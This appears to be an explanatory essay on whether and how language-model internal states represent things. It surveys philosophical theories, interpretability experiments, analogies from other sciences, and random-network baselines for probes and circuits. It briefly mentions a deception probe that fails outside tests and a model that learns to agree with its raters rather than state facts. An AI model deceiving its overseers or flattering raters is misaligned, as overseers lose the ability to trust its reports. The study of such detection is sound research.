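Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text could not learn what words mean. They imagined a very intelligent octopus that listens in on an underwater cable between two people on separate islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which and eventually replies in place of one of them. It may write sensibly about coconuts, but it has never come across one and has no way to connect the word with the thing.

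Williams argues that what an internal state means depends on how developers trained the model. In pre-training, a model predicts the next token in a text, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights according to how much probability the model gave the correct token. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news has not yet spread. A model that still gives "Warsaw" as the capital succeeds if its task is to predict what people write, and fails if its task is to state the facts. Pre-training reinforces only success at predicting what people write.

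Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the developers train the language model to produce responses that the second network scores highly. If the people prefer true and helpful answers, the process stabilises answers because of what they mean. Williams concludes that such a model can have the task of stating facts about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023).

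One weakness in this argument is that people can reward only answers that seem true to them. If they had not heard about Kraków either, they would prefer "Warsaw", and training would stabilise the false answer. We could then say that the model's task is to tell the truth and its training was imperfect, or that its task is to agree with the people who rate it. Feedback explains how facts can influence training, but it does not settle whether the model's internal states represent the facts or what raters believe.

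A model's overall task also does not determine what each of its states represents. Williams points out that a model that only predicts text might still track real geography as an intermediate step. To continue a text by someone who knows little geography, it could start from the real capitals and then introduce mistakes that the writer would be likely to make.

Claude 3 Sonnet also accepts images, but this does not show that its latent is about the bridge. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network trained on recordings of everything that millions of people have seen, heard and done. The network would predict the next few seconds of a recording, and would have no more direct access to the world than a language model has when it predicts the next token. They conclude that training on several kinds of data is neither necessary nor sufficient for states to be about things in the world.

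### Structural correspondence

A map represents a city partly because the relations between points on the map match the relations between places in the city. Theories of structural correspondence apply this idea to internal states. For example, rats have place cells, neurons that are each most active in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations excite each other strongly, so the connections between cells mirror the layout of the surroundings. In some models of route planning, a rat uses these connections to find a short path without moving.

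Researchers have found similar patterns in language models. Gurnee and Tegmark reported directions in activation space along which activations for historical events are ordered by date. Abdou and colleagues found that similar colours had somewhat similar activations in models trained only on text.

Matching relations are too common to fix content by themselves. As Williams notes, the distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog does not represent asteroids. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that relations between representations cannot fix meaning on their own either, because indefinitely many networks of representations are internally consistent. Something outside these networks has to determine which one fits our world.

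Most supporters of structural correspondence therefore require the system to exploit the match. Williams divides this requirement into two conditions. Later processing has to respond to the relations between the internal states, and the system's success has to depend on how well those relations match the external ones. A study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick gives some evidence that language models meet the first condition. The models they tested answered questions about capitals by adding a vector to an activation, such as one that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector to activations for other countries, it could turn "China" into "Beijing". Often it made the right capital more likely but didn't change the answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect.

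The second condition is harder to test because patterns in language resemble patterns in the world. If latents for sights in San Francisco were arranged like the sights themselves, the arrangement might also match how often guidebooks mention the sights together. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), such patterns in how people use words are how a model's numerical relations could come to be about the world. But if the latents match both the sights and the guidebook mentions, we still have to find out which match the model uses.

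Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a layer represents real capitals or word statistics. Some countries appear in text more often with a large city than with their capital, as Australia probably does with Sydney. A researcher could adjust the layer so that its activations match real capitals more closely, then adjust it to match word statistics instead, and compare how each change affects the model's success. Success would mean giving more probable continuations for a model with only pre-training, and more accurate answers for one also trained on human feedback.

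No one had run this comparison when Williams wrote, but a 2023 study by Chen, Gan and colleagues came close. They moved the activations for cities towards or away from the cities' real coordinates. Moving them away made two language models much worse at naming the right country, while moving them closer helped only a little. They did not test a rival arrangement based on word statistics. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, although both models had only learned to predict text.

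Some researchers go further and argue from structure that large models develop similar internal geometries because they all approximate the same underlying reality, a claim known as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Landau and Keren reply that a geometry shared by two models does not determine what either model's states are about. They also cite a 2026 paper in which Gröger and colleagues proved that larger models have more opportunities for accidental similarity. After Gröger and colleagues controlled for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, although some local ones remained.

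### Harding's conditions and Yetman's

Harding turns ideas that most of these theories share into the three testable conditions introduced in the opening section: information, use and possible misrepresentation. In Harding's example, BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb.

To test for information, a researcher trains a probe to identify parts of speech and checks that its average loss on new inputs is below some threshold. To test for use, the researcher changes the activations so that probes predict the part of speech with less certainty, and leaves everything else unchanged. If BERT then does worse at judging sentences, it was using the information. The change has to work on every probe that could plausibly resemble how later layers read the activation. Harding suggests that these probes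 should be linear and no larger than necessary, but treats both restrictions as provisional.

Harding describes testing for misrepresentation with interventions that change which label the later layers use for a word. If making those layers treat "waltzes" as a noun caused BERT to accept the sentence, this would support the researcher's explanation of the error.

The evidence on the Golden Gate latent only partly meets these conditions. Tests of how it responds to different inputs support the information condition. The steering experiment shows that the latent can change what Claude writes, which Beckmann and Queloz take as evidence that Claude exploits it. But an activation ten times above the normal maximum may work in ways that ordinary activations do not. A better test of use would remove the latent's contribution and check whether Claude gets worse at answering questions about the bridge.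 Getting worse at these but not at questions about the Eiffel Tower would also count against the landmark reading.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats a pattern of activations that meets Harding's conditions as a representation. Harding more cautiously calls the conditions building blocks for a theory, although researchers could treat them as a rough definition in practice. Harding also lets the researcher stipulate the task, deliberately leaving open whether a representation's content is about text or the world.

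Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that together are sufficient for a state to represent a feature. The state must carry information about the feature, and the system must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that persists through small changes in circumstances. The state must also play a mechanistic role in that behaviour, meaning that it is one of the causes in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

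The mechanistic-role condition excludes most of what a state merely correlates with. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink at the factory that printed it. Someone navigating with the map behaves in ways that relate to the streets but not to the ink, so the map represents only the streets. To test the condition in a language model, a researcher would change the state and check whether the model's behaviour changes in a way that fits the state's supposed content. Yetman expects a representation to help explain how a model performs many tasks, just as the map helps with any journey in the city. Changing the Golden Gate latent should therefore affect what Claude says about the bridge's colour, its location and how to cross it.

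Yetman drops the misrepresentation condition because a representation's accuracy does not determine whether its user succeeds. A driver who keeps to the highways can manage with a map that is wrong about everything else, and someone who always holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost. But the first map still misrepresents the side streets, so these examples do not show that a state could be a representation without being able to misrepresent.

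Without a standard of error, we also lose one way to reject the reading with "or". If Claude describes the Lisbon photograph as the Golden Gate Bridge, its behaviour varies with both bridges, and the latent's mechanistic role does not show that either case is a mistake. We can't use this condition to determine whether the latent represents the bridge or texts about it, because what Claude says about the bridge is also a response to text. Yetman deliberately leaves that question open.

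Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that theories of content usually presuppose that a system has representations and explain only what those representations are about. Neural networks have states that compress statistical patterns, but for a state to be a representation in Wu's stronger sense, later processing must be sensitive to what the state is about, and an error must count as a failure within the system's own organisation. When Claude claimed to be a bridge, human readers could see the mistake. By Wu's standard, we would also need to know whether anything in Claude's own processing treated the claim as a mistake.

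### Can a network's internal relations fix its content?

On all these theories, meaning depends on something outside the network, such as its history or surroundings. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) tests whether relations inside the network might be enough. The same string of bits can be an image or a piece of music, depending on the program that opens it. Lässig argues that conscious states cannot be ambiguous in this way, and asks whether a neural network's states can be unambiguous too.

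Lässig trained small networks to classify MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Each network had ten output neurons, one for each digit, and each output neuron had 50 incoming weights. Lässig shuffled the output neurons and tried to recover their digits as follows:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the weights of every pair of output neurons, which gives a 10 × 10 table.
2. Average the tables of five other networks whose neurons are in a known order, to make a reference.
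3. Try all 3,628,800 possible orders of the shuffled neurons, and choose the one whose table is closest to the reference.

Lässig also trained a separate network, a decoder, to identify a neuron's digit from the table of similarities. Guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Training of the digit networks | Search over all orders | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| With dropout | 100% | about 75% |
| Standard | 38% | about 25% |
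| None | 12% | about 10% |

The two kinds of trained network classified digits about equally well, so good performance does not guarantee that the relations identify each neuron. In the standard networks, many wrong orders matched the reference almost as well as the right one. The search also worked well when the reference came from networks with different hidden layers.

The search's accuracy also depended on the number of output neurons. With only two, it did no better than chance, because the single similarity between them stays the same if they swap places. Information alone could not distinguish *a*, *b* and *ab* in the two-number layer for a similar reason. As Lässig included more neurons, the relations became less symmetrical and accuracy improved relative to chance.

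In a second experiment, a decoder again used relations between weights, but to estimate how far each input neuron's pixel was from the centre of the image. This time it did better on standard networks, explaining 84% of the variance, compared with 70% for networks with dropout.

One objection is that the reference and the trained decoder are outside interpreters. Lässig replies that they detect a pattern that recurs across networks, whereas a file format is an arbitrary convention. This seems right about the pattern, but the labels came from networks whose digits Lässig already knew. Suppose people in another country wrote the number four with the shape "7". A network trained there on the same images could have the same weights, and the search would label one of its neurons "seven" even though the network's users would all take it to mean four. We can tell from the relations which of ten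 familiar classes a neuron belongs to, but not whether the class is a number, a shape or a label.

Lässig acknowledges that the experiments measure ambiguity only within a known context, which includes the dataset and the kind of property to decode. Lässig considers this a practical limitation, because a decoder could also tell with 99.8% accuracy whether a network with dropout had learned digits or items of clothing. But that decoder had only two datasets to choose from, and Lässig had labelled examples of both.

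Cosine similarities between weights, like those between activations, can change without affecting what the network does. If we add the same vector to the incoming weights of all ten output neurons, all ten scores change by the same amount and the network still chooses the same digit. The experiment shows that similar training tends to produce similar weights, which is useful for comparing networks, but a network could choose the same digits without this pattern.

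To identify the Golden Gate latent in this way, we would need other models whose latents already had reliable labels. If researchers had labelled one of those latents "Golden Gate Bridge" when it stood for texts about the bridge, we would copy their mistake even if the match were perfect.

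## How do other sciences handle answers that depend on the measurement?

Geographers, physicists, statisticians and neuroscientists found that answers change with the method before interpretability researchers did, and they have dealt with the problem in different ways. Some of their solutions carry over to neural networks better than others.

### Coastlines

To measure a coast on a map, we can open a pair of dividers to a fixed width *G*, walk them along the shore, and multiply the number of steps by *G*. For a circle, the result approaches the circumference as *G* shrinks, but for a real coast it keeps growing because narrower dividers follow more of the inlets.

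Lewis Fry Richardson collected such measurements. He was trying to develop a quantitative theory of the origins of wars, according to *Fractals, Self-Similarity, and Power Laws*. As Mandelbrot (1967), in *How long is the coast of Britain?*, reports, Richardson found that the lengths fit the formula

*L*(*G*) = *F* *G*<sup>1−*D*</sup>,

where *F* and *D* are constants for each coast. Halving *G* multiplies the length by 2<sup>*D*−1</sup>. The west coast of Britain, one of the most irregular Richardson could find, has a *D* of 1.25, so halving the dividers adds about 19%. South Africa's much smoother coast has a *D* of 1.02, and halving the dividers adds only 1.4%.

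Geographers could agree on a standard width, but Mandelbrot saw no natural choice, because coasts have features of every size. He proposed describing a coast by *D* instead, which he interpreted as a dimension. Suppose we replace a straight line with a zigzag of eight segments, each a quarter as long as the line, and then do the same to every new segment, without end. Each step doubles the total length, so the final curve is infinitely long. But the curve consists of 8 copies of itself, each a quarter of its size, so *D* = log 8 / log 4 = 1.5. A straight line consists of 4 such copies and has a *D* of 1, and a filled square consists of 16 and has a *D* of 2. A coast may therefore have no single length and still have a stable *D*. Mandelbrot claimed only that Richardson's measurements are compatible with real coasts behaving like these curves. Different definitions of dimension also often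 disagree.

Counts of features might have a stable exponent too. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary size is a little like the width of the dividers, since a larger dictionary often splits a broad latent into narrower ones. The researcher chooses the size, so the number of latents alone measures nothing. But we could fix how accurate the description must be and count the latents it needs. Suppose that only one latent may be active at a time, and that its direction must be within an angle *ε* of the activation. There are several possibilities:

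- If the activations lie along *M* separate directions, *M* latents are enough however small *ε* is.
- If they fill a circle, as activations for the time of day might, each latent covers an arc of 2*ε*. We need about *π*/*ε* latents, and halving *ε* doubles the number.
- If they cover the surface of a sphere, halving *ε* roughly quadruples the number.

The rate of growth could therefore help us tell a list of distinct features from a continuous range. Peng and colleagues found some of the same directions again in larger SAEs, which suggests that part of a dictionary stabilizes. This is not evidence that the total number of features levels off or grows at a steady rate.

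Even a steady rate might depend more on the text than on the network. SAEs recover common features first, so a researcher who trained them on text about rarer subjects could get a different exponent from the same model. A stable count also would not guarantee a stable list of features, because two SAEs of the same size can learn many different latents from the same layer. By contrast, two people who walk dividers of the same narrow width along the same map get almost the same length.

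### Entropy and the two kinds of argon

In thermodynamics, the answer depends on which variables the experimenter chooses to track. Suppose a partition divides a box into two equal halves, each with half a mole of gas at the same temperature and pressure. When we remove the partition, the gases mix. If they are different gases, the entropy rises by

Δ*S* = *nR* ln 2,

where *n* is the total number of moles and *R* is the gas constant. For one mole, this is about 5.8 joules per kelvin. The rise is the same however similar the two gases are, but if they are the same gas, it is zero. This sudden drop is known as the Gibbs paradox.

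Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, argues that the physicist J. Willard Gibbs had already explained the paradox in the 1870s. We define a thermodynamic state by a few large-scale variables, such as temperature, volume and chemical composition. The entropy is *k* log *W*, where *k* is a constant and *W* measures the range of microscopic arrangements compatible with those variables. Unlike energy, entropy is a property of this whole range rather than of one particular arrangement of atoms. Two experimenters who track different variables can therefore both be right when they assign different entropies to the same gas, even if the position and velocity of each atom are the same in both cases.

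To show that the choice has physical consequences, Jaynes imagines two kinds of argon that differ only in that the second can pass through an undiscovered element, Whifnium. Until someone discovers Whifnium, every possible experiment fits the assumption that mixing argon with argon leaves the entropy unchanged. After the discovery, an engineer can build a Whifnium piston that lets the second kind through and holds back the first. In the box above, half a mole of the first kind would push the piston as it expanded to twice its volume, doing ½*RT* ln 2, or about 860 joules, of work at 300 kelvin. A second piston, made of an element that lets only the first kind through, would yield another 860 joules. The total is *T*Δ*S*, which is what we would predict if we treated the two kinds as different gases.

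An observer who did not know about the two kinds of argon would see heat turn entirely into work while the gas apparently stayed the same. This would look like a violation of the second law of thermodynamics. Jaynes therefore restates the law so that it applies only to changes an experimenter can reproduce by manipulating the chosen variables. Someone who sees an apparent violation should look for a variable they have missed.

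*Yet another resolution of the Gibbs paradox* (2001) also reports the view that a system has many entropies and that the resolution of the experiment determines whether we should treat particles as distinguishable. *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026) treats entropy as a measure of ignorance and relates it to the work we can extract when gases mix.

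In *Entropy and knowledge*, Neumaier disagrees with this emphasis on knowledge. He accepts that entropy makes no sense without an adequate model of the system, but holds that any two adequate models give the same entropy. Before the discovery of Whifnium, a model with one kind of argon might seem adequate because it accounts for every experiment anyone can do, yet it gives a different entropy of mixing from a model with two kinds. Neumaier could reply that the first model was never adequate because it left out a real difference. But then we could not know that any current model was adequate, since it might also leave out a difference nobody has discovered.

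Linear probes can produce a similar illusion. They cannot read the product *ab* from a layer that outputs (*a*, *b*), but they can read it from a later layer that outputs *ab*. If we mistook their scores for the total information in each layer, we would conclude that the network had created information about *ab*, which the data-processing inequality rules out. As with the argon, the apparent violation would mean that we had missed something, in this case the product. As with the pistons, the added ability has a practical use, because a probe that can multiply lets a developer build an alarm.

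The comparison with physics fails for claims about which variables a network uses. Physicists studying a gas can choose whichever variables suit their experiment, because no part of the gas takes those variables as input. A network's later layers compute on the output of its earlier layers in a particular way, so researchers have less freedom to choose the variables when they make claims about use.

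### Rotating factors

Psychologists often give people many tests and use factor analysis to explain the correlations by a few unobserved factors, such as verbal ability. The model is

*x* = *Λf* + *e*,

where *x* lists a person's test scores (measured from the average), *f* lists their factors, *Λ* is a matrix of weights called loadings, and *e* is noise specific to each test. If the factors are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the covariance matrix of the scores is *ΛΛ*ᵀ + *Ψ*, where *Ψ* is the covariance of the noise.

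Now rotate the factors with an orthogonal matrix *Q*, for which *QQ*ᵀ is the identity matrix. The loadings become *ΛQ* and the factors become *Q*ᵀ*f*. The covariance is

(*ΛQ*)(*ΛQ*)ᵀ + *Ψ* = *ΛQQ*ᵀ*Λ*ᵀ + *Ψ* = *ΛΛ*ᵀ + *Ψ*,

exactly as before. However many people take the tests, their covariances cannot favour one rotation over another.

This can change what psychologists say about the mind. Suppose there are two verbal tests and two mathematical ones, and consider two sets of factors:

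| Tests | General ability | Verbal rather than mathematical | Verbal ability | Mathematical ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Mathematical | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

The last two columns come from rotating the first two by 45 degrees and reversing a sign. Both descriptions give a covariance of 0.40 between two tests of the same type and 0.32 between two tests of different types.

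Statisticians use a rule to choose between rotations. Under the best-known rule, varimax, they square the loadings, calculate the variance of the squares within each column, and choose the rotation with the largest total variance. This favours factors that have large loadings on some tests and small ones on others. When the factors are general ability and a contrast, the squares within each column are equal, so the total is 0. When the factors are verbal and mathematical ability, the squares in each column are 0.32 and 0.08, which have a variance of 0.0144. The total for the two columns is 0.0288, the largest that any rotation gives.

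An older rule, quartimax, maximises the sum of the fourth powers of all the loadings. This sum is about 0.52 for general ability and the contrast, compared with 0.44 for verbal and mathematical ability, so quartimax selects the first pair. The two rules give different descriptions of intelligence, which fit the same test scores equally well.

Rotating factors is like recoding a layer and adjusting the later weights. The sparsity penalty in an SAE, like varimax, selects axes for their simplicity. Researchers who look for a few main dimensions in brain activity have the same freedom. Poldrack (2020) points out in *The physics of representation* that they can legitimately either allow or forbid negative numbers in the decomposition.

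Network researchers, however, can use more information than covariances. Rotating factors leaves the distribution of scores unchanged if the factors follow a bell curve, but otherwise it changes the distribution's shape, and statisticians can use this to find the original axes. Theorems about sparse coding depend on a similar advantage, since sparse features are far from bell-shaped. Interpretability researchers can also examine the network's non-linear functions and the weights applied to a layer's output, whereas no one can inspect a person's verbal ability in this way.

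We may not need to choose axes if we only want to measure one property. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, calls a learned measurement stable if all acceptable training runs give approximately the same readings, apart from permitted changes of scale, even if their internal features differ. Accuracy doesn't guarantee stability. Two thermometers that rely on learned models could both pass the usual tests of prediction but disagree by an amount that depends on the temperature, and we should then doubt that either reliably measures temperature.

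We can test probes the same way, by training several and comparing their outputs on new inputs. If *b* never varied in the training data, this could reveal that some probes had learned *a* and others *ab*.

### Regrouping the counties of Iowa

Geographers often study averages for areas such as counties, whose boundaries are usually administrative choices. According to *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)* (Wong, 2004), Gehlke and Biehl noticed some effects of these choices in 1934. Openshaw and Taylor named the problem in 1979, after systematically testing how correlations changed with the boundaries. Across Iowa's 99 counties, they found a correlation of about 0.35 between the percentage of residents over 65 and the percentage of votes for the Republican presidential candidate, but merging the counties into larger zones could change it greatly.

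Four imaginary counties with equal populations show how this happens:

| County | Residents over 65 | Republican vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 10% |
| C | 30% | 40% |
| D | 40% | 30% |

The correlation is 0.6. If we merge A with B and C with D, 15% and 35% of the zones' residents are over 65, and their Republican vote shares are also 15% and 35%. The older zone is more Republican. If we instead merge A with C and B with D, 20% and 30% of the zones' residents are over 65, but their Republican vote shares are 30% and 20%. The older zone is now less Republican, although the residents and their votes are the same.

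Real data behave similarly. With figures for Iowa residents over 60, the correlation between counties is 0.22. Across 1,000 random groupings of the counties into six connected zones, the correlation ranges from −0.36 to 0.99. With 78 zones, it ranges only from 0.11 to 0.36. *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics* reports similar behaviour for artificial data arranged on the same map, so the cause is not a peculiarity of Iowa's voters.

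UCGIS's *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, a reference entry for geographers, distinguishes two ways the choice of geographic units can change a result. A scale effect comes from using larger or smaller units, and a zoning effect comes from drawing different boundaries around the same number of units. Geographers have no general solution for either. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) repeat Openshaw's 1984 judgement that this problem is among the most important unsolved ones in spatial analysis. Researchers can use the smallest units that make sense for their question, state which units they used, and check whether the result holds with other boundaries.

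In SAEs, changing the dictionary size is like changing the scale, and changing the seed is like redrawing the boundaries without changing the number of zones. The random groupings of Iowa show why comparing only two SAEs is a weak check. A result that holds in both may still vary widely across others.

Geographers have an advantage because people exist however the boundaries are drawn. A researcher who wants to know whether older people vote Republican can survey individual voters. An activation is made up of individual neurons, but a neuron need not be a meaningful unit, and it is still uncertain whether there are basic features that could play the role of voters. Latents also overlap, while each county belongs to a single zone.

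### Decoding the brain

Neuroscientists use decoders on brain activity much as interpretability researchers use probes, and they have to decide whether a successful decoder shows that the brain represents what was decoded. Poldrack describes a long dispute about a region on the underside of the brain. In 1997, Kanwisher and colleagues found that it responded more strongly to faces than to other objects, and named it the fusiform face area. Two years later, Gauthier and colleagues found that it also responded to cars in car experts and to birds in birdwatchers. They suggested that the region deals with anything a person is expert at telling apart, which for most people includes faces. In 2001, Haxby and colleagues showed that activity in the region distinguished other categories, such as cats, scissors and chairs.

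Successful decoding does not show which differences in activity affect the rest of the brain. If decoding were enough to establish what the region represents, the region would represent scissors as well as faces.

*Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (Walker, Pohl and colleagues, 2023) sets out four criteria that neuroscientists use to support stronger claims. Suppose people judge the tilt of a striped pattern, and researchers think some brain activity represents those people's uncertainty about the tilt.

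- **Sensitivity:** the activity changes when the uncertainty changes.
- **Specificity:** the activity still tracks the uncertainty when something related to it, such as the contrast of the image, stays fixed.
- **Invariance:** the activity does not change with an irrelevant property, such as the tilt itself, when the uncertainty stays fixed.
- **Functionality:** the activity causes behaviour, such as the person's report of how sure they are.

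The deception probe from the opening section that worked only during tests would fail the invariance criterion, because it gives a different output for the same statement outside a test.

Walker and colleagues hold that claims about representation are ultimately claims about causes, but they state their tests as statistical relationships because researchers often lack causal methods. A correlation between brain activity and a person's report is therefore only partial evidence of functionality.

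Even when researchers agree on criteria, their method influences what they find. Some estimate a person's uncertainty from the image or from the person's behaviour, then search the brain for activity that correlates with it. They often find it in regions far from the senses, such as the prefrontal cortex. Others assume a particular code by which neurons represent the tilt and calculate the uncertainty from the same neurons. They more often find it in the early visual cortex. Walker and colleagues think the results probably differ because the second approach looks only where the brain represents the tilt, so it cannot find a region that specialises in uncertainty. The two sets of findings are compatible, but using only one approach would give an incomplete map. Someone who probed a language model's confidence only in the layers that carry its answer could similarly miss confidence represented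 elsewhere.

### What stores a memory?

The dispute about the face area is over what it represents. Neuroscientists who study memory have a similar problem with vehicles, the physical things that carry a representation. An engram is a lasting change in the brain that stores a memory and helps bring it back. Candidates for the engram's vehicle include molecules, synapses (connections between neurons) and groups of neurons.

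Mace, in *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, separates two difficulties in identifying a memory's vehicle, the physical structure that stores it. The first, vehicle indefinity, is that researchers do not know where the vehicle's boundaries are. If they add some neurons to the group they think stores a memory, they may have a better estimate of the same vehicle or a different vehicle. The second, vehicle disjunctivism, is that they cannot tell whether neurons, synapses or molecules store the memory, because an intervention on neurons also affects the other two. Mace regards both as gaps in our knowledge, so they are cases of underdetermination, despite the name "vehicle indeterminacy".

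Scientists normally gain confidence in something by finding it again with other instruments, in other laboratories or in other animals. To do this for an engram, researchers may genetically modify animals so that active neurons glow green, and compare the patterns. But no two brains have the same neurons with the same connections. Mace argues in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* that researchers therefore have to coarse-grain, or ignore some of the detail. For example, they may compare only the percentage of active neurons in a region. This makes a match easier to find but also hides the differences between the candidates.

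Mace proposes conditions for doing this well, adapted from Shea's 2007 conditions for artificial networks. A type of vehicle should capture a property by which the system performs its task, leave out the details of particular patterns, recur in other systems that do the same task, and help explain their success. A pattern could satisfy these conditions and still not be the one the brain uses. Mace concludes that coarse-graining justifies neuroscientists' practice, but not some philosophers' claim that the vehicles neuroscientists find are real.

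Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they decide whether two SAEs share a latent. The usual threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.7, is a form of coarse-graining, and a lower threshold would increase the number of shared latents. Recurrence across seeds is therefore evidence about a type of latent that the researcher has partly defined by choosing the threshold.

Mace doubts that neuroscientists can change one part of a brain while holding the rest steady. In a neural network, a researcher can repeat the same input exactly, record every activation and change a single neuron, which makes it easier to test rival candidates separately. But this control does not settle where a vehicle's boundaries are. Méloux and colleagues, for example, found many valid circuits in one tiny XOR network.

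### Choosing a remedy

These fields have used four kinds of remedy, and the right one depends on the claim.

Finding an invariant removes the dependence on measurement, but the invariant is sometimes the answer to a different question. A walker can't work out how far it is along the coast from the exponent *D*. Similarly, the best score of a linear probe stays the same under any invertible linear recoding of a layer, but a developer can't use it to find which neuron to change.

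Fixing a convention, such as varimax or a standard SAE, lets researchers compare their results. The choice of convention is harmless when every option leads to the same predictions. When the options lead to different conclusions, as the two rules for rotating factors do about general ability, agreeing on one is not evidence that its result is true.

Reporting the scale works when each answer is correct for its own scale, as with the length of a coast measured in 100-kilometre steps. For a sparse autoencoder (SAE), this means reporting the dictionary size, the sparsity and the range of results across random seeds.

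Researchers who claim that a network uses a state need causal evidence. In Jaynes's example, the pistons separated two descriptions of argon and also produced work that an engineer could measure. But an intervention on a network also depends on an alignment map, and with no limit on the map, almost any algorithm for the task will pass the test. Researchers therefore still need a convention about which maps to allow, and a reason for it that doesn't come from the test itself.

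## How do interpretability researchers make representation claims testable?

Interpretability researchers can also take a warning about false positives from neuroscience. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The then-standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. It had tested thousands of small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 volumes have nothing to do with the photographs and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 500 will pass.

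*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a version of BERT with random weights. It tests whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlate with sentiment across 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the correlations are statistically significant at the 5% level, and a probe predicts sentiment better than chance.

Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations. The probe's result is harder to dismiss because random weights don't remove all information about the input. If different words still produce different activations, a probe can learn which activations go with praise.

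### Random networks as a baseline

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can have the same problem. The salmon paper cites a 2025 study in which Heap and colleagues found apparently interpretable features in randomly initialised transformers. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study as evidence that automated interpretability scores can be high even for random structure. These scores measure how well a written description of a latent predicts when the latent is active on new text. A latent that responds to one common word would score well, and random layers may keep words distinct enough for an SAE to find such a latent. A high score therefore doesn't show that the network learned anything.

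The salmon paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If *m* of *B* copies score at least as high as the trained network, then

*p* = (1 + *m*)/(*B* + 1).

This treats the trained network as one more draw. If training made no difference, the trained network and the *B* copies would all be equally likely to score highest, so the trained one would do so with probability 1/(*B* + 1). That is about 0.048 for 20 copies and 0.0099 for 100.

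The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random copies each. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. The significance threshold was 0.05, so at least five of the 100 copies matched the trained network. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed.

The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. Here the random copies kept the trained token embeddings. A probe on those embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and a probe after the random layers explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random copies, and by the final layers the difference was statistically clear.

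A layer that fails the test may still carry the information. The paper points out that much of the information about parts of speech is already in BERT's token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. A comparison with guessing is therefore enough to support the claim that a layer carries the information, but claiming that the network computed it requires a comparison with random networks.

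The appropriate baseline depends on the claim. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, for example, randomise the labels instead of the network. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers or use a partly trained checkpoint. Randomly rotating a layer's activations gives a useful baseline for a claim about single neurons, but not for a linear probe's score, because the probe can undo the rotation.

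### Explanations as estimates

The salmon paper goes on to treat every explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. The researcher first specifies which questions about the network the explanation must answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer. The best explanation is the allowed one with the lowest average error,

*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*),

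where *D* is the measure of error. For a linear probe, the questions are about the value of a property on ordinary inputs, and the allowed explanations are linear maps. For interchange interventions, the questions are about the results of swaps, and IIA is 1 − *L*.

Whether there is one best explanation can depend on how we test the candidates. Suppose a network has an input *X*, which is 0 or 1. Two neurons, *A* and *B*, each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. If we test a circuit by setting the neurons outside it to 0, *A* alone reproduces every output, and so does *B* alone. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help us choose between them, because each has one neuron.

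Now suppose we also force *A* to 1 while *X* is 0. The network outputs 1, but the circuit with only *B* predicts 0. Forcing *B* to 1 rules out the circuit with only *A*, which leaves the circuit with both neurons. Extra tests can only reduce the number of explanations that predict every result correctly. In a large network, however, researchers may not know which interventions would separate rival explanations.

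### How much do circuits change?

If a circuit is an estimate, researchers should report how much it would change with different data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: the names task, making a verb agree with its subject, and choosing a year later than the one in the prompt.

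To find a circuit, researchers usually start by scoring each connection in the model. They run the model on an input *x*, replace the value the connection carries with its value from an altered input *x*′, and measure the change in the output:

score = *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x*′)) − *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x*)).

Here *M* is the value the connection carries and *Y* is a measure of the output. The researchers average each score over many inputs and use the averages to select connections for the circuit. Computing exact scores takes a huge number of runs, so many studies use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the scores from gradients.

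The scores vary a lot even before anyone selects a circuit. In GPT-2 Small, the exact score of a connection often had a standard deviation close to half its average. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

Méloux and colleagues then repeated the whole search on changed data. In one test, they used bootstrap resampling, building 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, with repeats allowed. The table gives averages over models and tasks. Overlap is again the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit.

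| Change to the data | Overlap between circuits | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

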